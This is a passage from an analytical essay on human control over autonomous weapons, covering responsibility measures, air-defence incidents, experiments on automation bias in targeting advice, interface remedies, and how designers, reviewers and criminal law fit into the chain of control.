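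If a strike needs a designer's choice, a commander's order and an operator's approval, all three people score 1, no matter how long before the strike they acted or how far away they were. The supplier of the drone's only battery also scores 1. An investigator has to decide beforehand whose choices count, because the formula doesn't determine this.

The formula also doesn't account for whether someone could realistically have chosen otherwise. In Trabucco's scenario, a rejection would presumably have stopped the strike, so the operator's silence was decisive and scores 1. The score would be the same whether the operator had 15 seconds or half a second, and whether or not the screen showed the six noncombatants.

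Douer and Meyer object that the measure is deterministic and is applied to one known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs to know how much people will contribute on average across uncertain future events. They add that people and machines working together are usually neither full substitutes nor full complements. The first objection matters to a weapon's designer but hardly to someone investigating a strike, who wants to know about that strike and can often establish what would have stopped it. The second is more serious because, when an operator's approval depends partly on a machine's advice, an investigator may be unable to tell what the operator would have done with different advice.

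### Three scores for one strike

Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian bus for an army lorry and recommends firing. The operator approves, and the drone destroys the bus. The designer chose the training images that led to the mistake, and the commander sent the drone to that road. The strike would not have happened if any one of the three had chosen differently. Over many earlier decisions, the drone recommended firing half the time, and the operator departed from its recommendations at random in 5% of cases.

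An assessor gives the designer a 5 for understanding the drone and a 1 for understanding their own responsibility. The commander gets a 1 for understanding the drone and a 5 for understanding their responsibility, and the operator gets a 2 for both. The assessor gives the highest score for both operational control and human involvement.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cascade model, as published | 5 out of 5 for the whole system |
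| Cascade model, one person at a time | 2 out of 5 for the whole system |
| Responsibility Quantification model | 0.29 out of 1 for the operator |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 out of 1 for each person |

The results concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. The cascade model describes whether anyone was fit to be in control. The Responsibility Quantification model describes how predictable the operator's decisions usually are to someone who knows the recommendations. Degree of responsibility describes whether each choice was necessary for this strike. An official could make the same strike look well controlled or barely controlled by choosing which number to report as "the level of human control".

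Improving the weapon can move the scores in opposite directions or not at all. Suppose the drone is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, and the army replaces the operator with one who corrects all of those mistakes and overrides nothing else. The Responsibility Quantification score would stay at 0.29. The cascade score, calculated for one person at a time, would probably rise, because the new operator understands the drone. Of the three measures, the cascade score relies most on an assessor's opinion, and it is the only one that directly reflects competence. If the army instead added two approvers and required two of the three people to approve each strike, the cascade score could not fall, since it depends on the best marks. But the operator's degree of responsibility would fall to 1/2 for any strike that all three approved.

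None of the three formulas includes distance in time or space. If the designer had chosen the training images ten years earlier, every number in the table would be the same. The designer has no separate score in the Responsibility Quantification model, which counts the effects of those images as part of the machine's contribution.

The 2026 score for autonomous cyber weapons includes time, but a drone that gave its operator an hour's warning would score well even if the operator approved everything. Adding warning time to the other scores would not solve this, because someone would have to decide how many minutes of warning make up for an operator who doesn't understand the drone.

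## Whether people close to a strike control it

A rule that a person must approve each attack assumes that somebody close to a strike can control it. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks depends on the same assumption, as does any limit on the time since the last human decision. The proximity scale itself doesn't, since it orders reasons and doesn't measure who has more control. Air defence provides real cases for testing this assumption, because its crews have worked within seconds or minutes of strikes by highly automated weapons since the 1980s.

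### Air defence crews

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew engage them. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

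The airliner had been in the air for only about seven minutes. The ship's records showed it climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members told the captain that a fighter was descending towards them. The captain had the authority to hold fire, but the information he received was wrong. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which people discard a machine's good advice in favour of their own judgement. That may be too simple, because a crew can misread a display without distrusting it.

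American Patriot missile batteries made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 one shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, and on 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that started with an error in an automated aid and got worse because of an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

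The crew that hit the Tornado saw a track that the system had classed as an incoming anti-radar missile, and they received no friendly signal from it. They had about a minute to decide. They could have held fire, but they had no quick way to check the label, and if it had been correct, waiting might have killed them.

In a 2021 study of the history of automation in air defence, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that automation had left operators with a role that is both very small and almost impossibly demanding. Operators mostly watch, but with little warning they have to judge whether a machine that handles more data than they can has made a mistake.

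The Vincennes's captain and the crew that hit the Tornado would each score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because a different choice would have saved the aircraft. They did much worse on tracking, because their missiles destroyed an airliner and a friendly jet that they presumably wanted to spare. Being close let them decide whether a missile launched, but it didn't ensure that the result matched their intentions.

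The two mistakes also call for opposite corrections, so "trust the machine less" is poor general advice. Suppose a person and a machine each label an aircraft as friend or enemy. The person is right with probability *p*, the machine with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the machine is the one in the right are

*q*(1 − *p*) : *p*(1 − *q*)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should therefore defer to the machine exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.9, the machine is right in about 79% of disagreements. But *q* changes with the weather, the enemy and the state of the equipment. An operator who doesn't know roughly the current value of *q* has no good way to settle a disagreement.

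### Experiments on advice about targets

Most of the experimental evidence dates from before 2025. In the largest study, Horowitz and Kahn showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. People had 7 or 10 seconds per picture. After answering, they usually got a second opinion, said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The second opinion was right half the time.

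People changed their answer in 23% of cases. This kind of advice contradicts people half the time, however accurate they are, and people seldom change an answer when the adviser agrees with it. So they probably changed their answer in about 46% of disagreements.

People with moderate background knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make operators defer to it more than no introduction would.

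Switching is only an indirect sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability warrants. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Those who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every one wrong.

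Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. This time they looked separately at wrong advice from the AI on the easier pictures, where people could check the answer themselves. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimate that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

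The real gap between cadets and civilians may be wider, because wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer. If people's first answers were right as often as during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), wrong advice led cadets to give up about one in ten of their correct answers and civilians about one in three.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues say they did not test what caused the difference. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer, because only about half of the trials contained correct advice.

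A more serious limit is that the experiment covered only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. It did not cover errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Those are the main concern with a human on the loop, whose whole job is to notice a bad strike and stop it. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies, so they may supervise a better weapon less well.

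### A robot's advice about killing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were flying a simulated armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

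| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to these decisions. A more humanlike manner had only a small effect. When the robot agreed with them, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

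Participants could look at the picture for as long as they wanted while choosing. More time would have helped them little, because the symbol was no longer there to examine. They were also unsure, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100.

Whether "overtrust" is a fair word depends on what the participants could have known. The robot warned them that it could be wrong, but nobody told them how often it was wrong, and they got no feedback during the task. By the formula above, deferring was sensible if the robot was right more than 72% of the time, and a machine built to process images might well have been that accurate. They guessed that *q* was high, but it wasn't. An operator who approves strikes from a new system without being told how earlier strikes turned out is in much the same position.

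The participants were not soldiers. Holbrook and colleagues also say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, so the percentages should not be applied to drone crews. But the results still show that a person who makes the final decision on a killing, and takes it seriously, may add nothing to a machine's assessment, or make the outcome worse by abandoning a sound judgment of their own.

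A newer study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that familiarity with a robot adviser does not stop people from being swayed by its advice. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser in a realistic command exercise. They then faced an invented war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 49% of those with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human one changed their choice. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite.

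Every group received advice, so some of the cadets might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. But the figures for robots and humans were similar, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to machines. A human deputy who is always beside the commander could have the same influence.

### Feeling in control

Operators can also be wrong about how much control they have. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. They measure it by asking people directly or through intentional binding, in which people perceive a shorter delay between an action and its result when they feel responsible for the result.

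*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024), a thesis that Mecacci supervised, reviews earlier experiments on how automation affects this feeling. Most of the findings come from simple tasks. In a much-cited 2012 experiment, Berberian and colleagues had people resolve conflicts between aircraft routes at four levels of automation, from none to full. The more the machine did, the less agency people felt, on both kinds of measure.

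In other experiments, however, people still felt in control when a computer intervened. Wen and colleagues (2015) had people steer a dot across a screen with a computer's help. Although the computer blocked many of their commands, they reported more control than when they steered alone, apparently because they were better at getting the dot to its goal. Inoue and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect even when they told people about the help beforehand. In a 2021 driving study, automatic slowing did little to reduce drivers' feeling of control as long as they could predict it and it fitted what they were trying to do.

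Tiebosch argues that the proximity scale explains the difference. People lose little sense of agency when a machine overrides a proximal intention to serve their own distal intention, as Lucy's car did in the fog. But in the 2012 experiment, the machine took over the decisions as well as the movements. A study of remotely operated construction machines also fits this explanation, since operators felt much less agency when the machine pursued the goal in its own way than when it helped them along a path. A goal usually allows several paths, so the machine was overriding choices that did not conflict with the goal.

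This is a good account of when people feel in control, but it gives the Delft theory less support than Tiebosch thinks, because people can feel more in control without having more control. In a virtual-reality experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues (2021), participants felt more in control of the object they were moving when the display hid half of the error in their movements, although they moved no more accurately. Metcalfe and Greene had earlier found that good results strengthen the feeling even when people know that something else is producing them.

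This suggests that an operator whose drone nearly always hits the intended target may come to feel in control of strikes they couldn't have stopped. Asking operators whether they felt in control would be a cheap way to test a weapon, but the most reliable machine could score highest whatever the operators were able to do. The opposite mismatch can also occur, as when Douer and Meyer's students contributed more than their poor eyesight for the task justified.

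Physical readiness is also a poor test of control. Tiebosch cites a 2018 driving study by Victor and colleagues in which people were worse at avoiding a crash when the car was partly driving itself, even with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

The usual measures of agency may also miss the part that matters most in a strike. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that these measures tie agency to movement and its visible effects and leave out choices such as refraining or changing one's mind. An operator who decides not to fire on a vehicle has exercised control without pressing anything.

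### Making people check

Some remedies, known as cognitive forcing, change the interface so that people have to think before they decide. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making operators deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

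In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) proposes requiring operators to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target before they approve an attack. Holland Michel also wants to replace "meaningful" control with "mindful" control, arguing that an operator can have every means of intervening, such as a kill switch, and never use them.

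The two large experiments on target advice give some reason to doubt the value of deliberating first. Both had people commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and Holbrook and colleagues also had them rate their confidence in it. People still switched their answer in most disagreements with the robot, and probably in nearly half of those with the advisers in the aircraft study. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so committing early may have helped somewhat, but not enough to stop people from switching often.

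A cross-check is more promising because it can give the operator information that the machine lacks, but its value depends on where that information comes from. For example, civilians might be present at 5 in every 100 recommended targets. If a second source reveals them in four of those five cases and operators refuse those strikes, 1 bad strike remains. If the second source is only another view from the camera that missed the civilians, all 5 may remain, and the operator will be more confident about each one. Repetition could also turn the check into the kind of checklist that Holland Michel warns against.

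Another proposal is the reflection machine, which asks users questions that prompt a second look at their decision. Haselager, van de Groes and van Hooff developed the idea for doctors who use diagnostic software. The software still makes its recommendation, and a separate system asks the questions. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) sort such questions into types, drawing on Socratic questioning and an existing bank of questions about AI explanations. Two medical and three educational researchers commented on the scheme. Their comments are useful for refining it but provide little evidence on whether doctors who face the questions decide better.

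Haselager and Mecacci connect the idea to the proximity scale in a chapter of Edward Elgar Publishing's *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), under the title "Reflection machines and the proximity scale of reasons". The scale could certainly help someone write the questions for a weapon. A hypothetical set might run from proximal to distal:

- What in this picture, apart from the label, shows that the vehicle is military?
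- The plan allows strikes only in remote areas. Where will the vehicle be when the missile lands?
- What would have to be true for this strike to be unlawful, and how would you know?

Asking the second question might have saved the six people in Trabucco's scenario, because it shows the planner's reason to an operator who otherwise sees only a vehicle and a countdown. But 15 seconds is perhaps enough time for one question, and somebody would have to choose it beforehand.

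In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) defend this kind of friction on moral grounds. They argue that deference interferes with operators' own agency and with their duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. This would be a reason to slow operators down even if deferring usually gave the right answer. That reason is harder to defend to the people near the target. If the machine is more accurate than the operator, questions that lead the operator to overrule it more often will lead to more deaths, and the victims may not care whose judgement was exercised. Good questions would have to make operators better at telling when to defer, not just make them hesitate.

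*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) accepts that forcing and similar steps have reduced overreliance, but notes that research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly looked at single sessions. Over time, professionals who get used to a machine that prompts them to reflect might lose the ability to do it unprompted, and an army would discover the loss when the prompts failed.

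### What a nearby person needs

Closeness is useful to someone who has time, information, understanding and a working means to intervene, and none of these can make up for the lack of another. The Vincennes's captain could have stopped the launch but was mistaken about the situation, and Holbrook's participants had unlimited time but nothing to look at. Another approver in either case would probably have had the same problem.

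A warning has to give the operator enough time to notice a problem, check it, decide, and get the weapon to stop. If these steps take 5, 40, 10 and 10 seconds, they total 65 seconds, so a 60-second warning is too short, mainly because of the careful check. An operator who skipped the check could respond in time, but would again be relying on the label.

People also have less time for each decision when they have more decisions to make. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven, software that helps identify targets, needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each of the 20 was responsible for about a hundred times as many. US forces have since used Maven extensively in the war against Iran, where it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes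 that used to take hours or days. This doesn't prove that the decisions were worse, but even if a human approved every strike in both cases, each strike received much less human attention with Maven.

The operator's information has to include something that the machine's recommendation doesn't already contain. Otherwise the operator can only repeat the recommendation or guess. Understanding means knowing how reliable the machine is in conditions like the current ones, and so when to overrule it. The obvious way for operators to learn this is to practice with feedback. The cadets gave a hint that people can use such knowledge. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while civilians of their age hardly distinguished between the two.

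People who have the means to intervene in a strike also need permission to use it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors should be attributed to the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not to operator bias. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to recommend people as targets, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used the software reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If so, commanders further from the strike had already decided how many mistaken recommendations were acceptable, and giving operators more time would not have changed that.

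## How design decisions are counted

Measures of human control differ in whether they treat a weapon's designers as part of the control over a strike. Designers can determine how many mistakes there will be before any commander sees the weapon, and commanders can decide how many are acceptable long before an operator sees a target.

### From a training set to a burning lorry

In an invented example, a company builds a drone that finds lorries and recommends which ones to attack. Its software learns from 10,000 labelled photographs of lorries, 9,800 of them military. The army had plenty of pictures of enemy vehicles, and nobody paid for more pictures of civilian ones. The finished software recognises 99% of military lorries but mistakes 20% of civilian lorries for military ones.

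A test on photographs with the same mix would hide the problem. Only one photograph in fifty shows a civilian lorry, so the software gets 98.6% right overall.

The army then sends the drone to a road where nine lorries in ten are civilian. Of every 1,000 that pass, the drone recommends attacking 99 of the 100 military ones and 180 of the 900 civilian ones. Almost two-thirds of its recommendations are wrong. Several people after the designers could still prevent a wrong strike, or at least the next one:

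| Person | Possible correction | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Test civilian lorries separately and send the software back | That the army will use the drone near civilian traffic |
| Weapon reviewer | Approve the drone only for areas without civilian traffic | The 20% error rate |
| Commander | Keep the drone away from the road | The reviewer's limit and the traffic on the road |
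| Operator | Reject the recommendation | What sets this lorry apart from a military one |
| Investigator | Have the army ground the drones until the company retrains the software | That the lorry was civilian and the software misread it |

Only the developers can remove the fault. Everyone after them has to work around it, usually by giving up some of the drone's uses. Most of the corrections also depend on somebody measuring the error rate for civilian lorries and passing it on, because it cannot be worked out from the overall figure of 98.6%.

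The operator has the hardest job because they must reject 180 of every 279 recommendations. If the screen lists the software as 98.6% accurate, an unsure operator has good reason to approve. The decision to display that figure then makes the operator's decisions about the photographs worse.

### What each measure makes of the photographs

Designers' reasons are fairly distal on the proximity scale. If the order that Calvert and colleagues use for cars also applies to drones, these reasons lie between the law and the commander's plan. The developers wanted to find enemy lorries, and that reason affects a strike through the commander's plan and the operator's approval.

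The shortage of civilian pictures is harder to place on the scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that infrastructure such as road signs can reflect the intentions of the people who designed it, and so can a training set. But nobody intended the drone to confuse civilian lorries with military ones. At most, somebody wanted to save money, which explains the missing pictures but isn't a reason to attack this lorry. The scale orders reasons, so an oversight has no position on it. It counts only as a failure of tracking, because the drone doesn't respond to anybody's wish to spare civilian drivers.

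Measures based on time start from the last human decision, so they leave out the photographs. The drone would misread the same lorry whether one second had passed since the operator's approval or ten hours since the commander's order.

Causal measures can give the designer a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum and the same as the operator's, if a better training set would have prevented the strike. But the software makes some mistakes with any training set, so an investigator may not know whether better data would have prevented this one. Suppose that more civilian pictures would have cut the error rate for civilian lorries from 20% to 4%, so that the drone recommended attacking 36 of the 900 civilian lorries instead of 180. At least 144 of the 180 wrong recommendations would not have occurred, so there is at least an 80% chance that any given one of the 180 was due to the training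 set.

An investigator who has the drone's sensor recording could do better by running it through the retrained software. That would show what the drone would have recommended, but not how the operator would have responded to a different recommendation. Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification model has no score for the designer.

### The case for counting design as control

Lena Trabucco, who wrote the scenario of the drone that fires without an answer, has made the fullest case for including designers. Trabucco's three-article series in *International Law Studies* divides a weapon's life cycle into design and development, operational deployment, and tactical engagement, and examines who decides what at each stage. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, Trabucco's 2025 summary of the series for Just Security, describes control as a chain of judgements that people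 build into a weapon over its lifetime.

Developers choose the machine-learning technique, collect and clean the data, and decide what the operator's screen shows. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon misidentify targets systematically, as in the lorry example, and a poor display can overload operators or push them towards one answer. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and limit where, for how long and against what it is used. They also train units and oversee updates. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and call off attacks.

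Trabucco concludes that operators have, in some ways, the least control of the three groups. They get tired, they defer to machines, and they may have to keep up with a weapon that works faster than they can. The limits a commander sets can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention. Commanders need a thorough understanding of the weapon's risks, but Trabucco doesn't expect them to write code, any more than armies expect them to know the physics of bullets. In the lorry example, the commander would need one number and an idea of what it means on a busy road.

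Designers also have more influence because their training set affects every drone that runs the software, while a careless operator affects only the strikes they handle. If 50 drones each watch 1,000 lorries on similar roads, they will make 9,000 wrong recommendations. Better training photographs would have prevented at least 7,200 of these, more than any single operator could have prevented.

Merel Ekelhof reached a related conclusion by studying how air forces already attack targets. In a case study for the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, other people approve the target, estimate the harm to civilians, recommend the weapons and choose the points of impact. The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound and presses the release at the computer's suggested time. Satellite signals guide the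 bombs the rest of the way. The pilot typically doesn't see the target and never analyses whether the attack is lawful.

Ekelhof thinks it is better to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions than whether the pilot merely obeys a computer or makes an informed decision because the briefing described the target. On this account, many people share control at different points in the targeting process, and some make their decisions before anyone has considered which weapon to use. The argument draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

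Ekelhof's example is strong evidence against a rule that counts only the person who releases the weapon, but weaker evidence for counting designers. The analysts, lawyers and commanders in the example never touched the bombs, but they all worked on attacking this compound, while the engineers who built the guidance system had never heard of it.

Umbrello's two-level proposal combines Ekelhof's account of military planning with the Delft theory. At the operational level, planners choose targets, estimate harm to civilians and set limits. At the design level, engineers make the weapon respond to the reasons of the people who will use it. The levels depend on each other because engineers need to know what planners will want and what the law will require of them, and planners can't responsibly choose a weapon without knowing how it behaves.

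The two levels help investigators locate a fault. If a weapon kills civilians within limits that planners lawfully accepted, the deaths trace back to the plan. If it kills many more than the planners accepted, investigators turn to the design level to find out whether engineers built the weapon to respond to the planners' intentions. Umbrello also wants people who plan operations to join design teams. A planner on the lorry project could have told the engineers that most of the traffic would be civilian, which they may have had no reason to know.

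Umbrello argues that even "full" autonomy is unproblematic if both levels work, because a military plan always limits what a weapon within it can do. That claim is too strong for the lorry example, where the drone stays within its plan and most of its recommendations are still wrong. Umbrello accepts that planning may not be enough for weapons on the ground, where the situation often changes after planning ends, and that more then depends on the design.

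### The case against

Designers know what kinds of objects a weapon may encounter, but not the circumstances of a particular attack. Even if the weapon could detect lorries perfectly, its designers couldn't decide in advance what it should do about every lorry. A civilian lorry full of ammunition may be a lawful target, and an army lorry full of prisoners would be a terrible one. The relevant facts may not exist until years after the design team has broken up. If the law requires somebody to assess the context of each attack, as the ICRC maintains, designers can't make that assessment for them.

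The engineers' choices are also general. Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, cites a reply in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) in which Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack hold that programmers may control a weapon's specific behaviour and effects as well as an abstract range of behaviour. They are right that a general choice can settle a particular case if nobody changes the result later. The photographs determined that lorries of a certain shape would count as military, whoever was driving them, but the engineers didn't know that they were settling this. They had great influence over which lorry burned but exercised no judgement about it, and a measure of control should be able to separate influence from judgement.

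Another difficulty is that when many people contribute to a result, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bo admits that even "programmer" is a simplification, because data labellers, component makers and other developers also help develop a weapon. In the lorry example, a contractor might have collected the photographs, an engineer chosen the mix, a tester reused it, and a manager approved the release. Each could truthfully say that someone else was supposed to check for civilian lorries.

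Responsibility doesn't have to shrink as the number of people grows, so the more practical danger is that nobody looks. Suppose five people each have an independent 50% chance of noticing the missing pictures. The chance that all five miss them is about 3%. If each relies on the others, and so has only a 10% chance of noticing, that rises to 59%. Adding people to a life cycle therefore makes it safer only if they know what they should check.

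The most serious objection to counting design as control is that people design every weapon. If design were enough, no weapon could lack human control, including one that attacks anything that moves. A state could then accept a treaty requiring human control without changing anything.

This worry has some basis in American policy, where Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, find two kinds of human control. Direct control concerns how much a machine depends on people, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is how much people can trust its performance. They quote an American delegation telling the UN expert group that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". The delegation had a fair point about operators, since someone who reflexively approves every recommendation exercises little judgement. But trusting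 a machine's performance isn't the same as controlling it, because people can have excellent reasons to trust a weapon that none of them can direct or stop.

Trabucco warns that states cannot rely on vague assurances and must specify who exercises judgement, where and when. A state that named its designers would meet part of this demand, but it would still have to show that they had exercised judgement.

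### What tracing demands of designers

Counting design decisions does not make every weapon controlled, despite the objection that it would. Tracing requires at least one person who understands both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for it, and many designers would not meet that requirement. An engineer who never measured the error rate for civilian lorries doesn't understand what the drone can do, and one who measured it but regarded civilian deaths as purely the army's concern doesn't understand their own responsibility. If no one else understands both, the drone fails the test, however many people built it.

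The reply has a loophole, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition also accepts a person who is merely "in the position to understand". A state could appoint an officer with access to all the technical files and claim that this officer was in that position. Whether the claim is true depends on the officer's training, the time available to read the files, and whether the files contain the error rate. A government that relied on tracing would need to give evidence on all three, because the appointment alone doesn't establish them.

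Tracing an outcome to an engineer also doesn't mean that the engineer knew about the particular attack. An engineer may understand the drone perfectly and be asleep on another continent when it finds the lorry. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide written by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark with input from 49 specialists, sets a stricter standard, though for human agency rather than control. A person has agency if they can understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in a relevant context, decide what to do in good time, and act in a way that affects its use. The engineer could meet all three conditions when deciding whether to release the software, but would fail the last two for the strike itself.

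It seems right, then, to count design as control over the kinds of mistake that designers can foresee and prevent. That is a large part of control, and it was probably the most important part in the case of the lorry. But design decisions don't include a judgement about the attack, so they can't replace one.

### Weapon reviews

Lawyers use different tests for remote causes depending on the purpose. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". States created this duty to keep unlawful weapons out of use rather than to assign blame after a strike, so the designer's distance from the strike does not prevent a review of the design. The reviewer starts with the design and examines how the armed forces expect to use it.

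Trabucco argues that a state must scrutinise design choices to fulfil this duty for an AI-enabled weapon. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from the lorry drone's overall accuracy, and would need its error rate for civilian lorries and the civilian share of traffic where it will fly. The drone might be lawful over a desert that civilians never cross but unlawful over the road, so the sensible result would be approval with limits.

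Reviews are hard to time because software can change a weapon after it has been reviewed. Trabucco says that commanders may have to arrange legal reviews of substantially altered systems, but it isn't obvious what counts as substantial. Adding 2,000 photographs may change thousands of the drone's recommendations without changing its appearance. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, which focuses on software that supports military decisions, argues that militaries should build legality into a system throughout its life cycle, with reviews as one part of that work.

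A weapons review concerns the state's duty, so it doesn't measure any individual's control. A careless reviewer may put the state in breach of that duty even though no one has committed a crime. A drone may also hit the wrong lorry after a careful reviewer has approved it.

### Programmers and criminal law

Criminal courts decide the narrower question of whether a particular person deserves punishment for a particular harm. Bo examines when a programmer could be guilty of a war crime, focusing on indiscriminate attacks, which strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

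Prosecutors first have to show that the programmer caused the crime. The usual starting point is the "but-for" test, under which a person's act caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. Bo notes that this test can include too many people when a result has many necessary conditions, as a wrong strike does. The contractor who supplied the photographs and the technician who charged the drone's battery would both count as causes. Some courts and scholars therefore also require that the result was foreseeable, and others that it fell within the risk that made the act wrongful.

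Bo favours combining foreseeability with a person's "functional obligations", the risks it was their job to prevent. A programmer could then be responsible for a badly designed algorithm but not for labels another company got wrong, or for jamming nobody could have foreseen. This handles the problem of many hands better than dividing blame equally, because it starts from what each person was supposed to do. But it depends on a company assigning the work clearly. Bo suggests that a car's human–machine interface arguably falls outside its programmers' obligations, whereas Trabucco lists a weapon's interface among its developers' decisions. Both can be right if other developers build the interface, but an investigator then has to find out who they were.

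Data problems are harder still. Bo recognises that a weapon can misidentify targets if data is missing or the training data differs from reality. But Bo assumes that programmers don't yet know enough about the robustness of data and of some kinds of machine learning to have a legal duty of care over them. That seems too generous to the lorry drone's programmers, because anyone could have found the shortage in the training data by counting the labels.

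The programmer's state of mind matters as much as the cause. Someone who deliberately builds a weapon to kill civilians is an easy case. For unintended harm, Bo separates recklessness, in which a person knows of a substantial risk and disregards it, from negligence, in which the person should have known but didn't. Negligence can support a conviction for a death on the road, but not for a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers still dispute whether it is under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court.

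An engineer who knew about the 20% error rate and concealed it might be guilty of a war crime, while one who never measured it would be negligent at most, and so not a war criminal. Measuring control by criminal guilt would therefore imply that the second engineer had none, even though the choice of photographs had the same effect on the road in both cases.

Bo suggests that the tracing condition translates in criminal law into the requirement that risks be foreseeable. The two overlap, but tracing also requires people to recognise their own responsibility, whereas a court need not acquit someone who foresaw the deaths but believed someone else was responsible for them.

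Remoteness also affects whom prosecutors pursue. In March 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly watching television on a phone. American accident investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the case against the company. Bo sees this as typical of a tendency to blame the user.

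The Asser Institute's *In or out of control* reports Bo's view that criminal responsibility is a last resort, and that emphasizing it too much could hold back technology that might reduce casualties. Product liability or state responsibility may suit many cases better. The army can pay compensation for the burnt lorry, for example, without anyone having to prove what one engineer was thinking.

### One causal step

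The law of war has a more direct test of causal distance. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against another. "Directly" means that the harm follows in one causal step.

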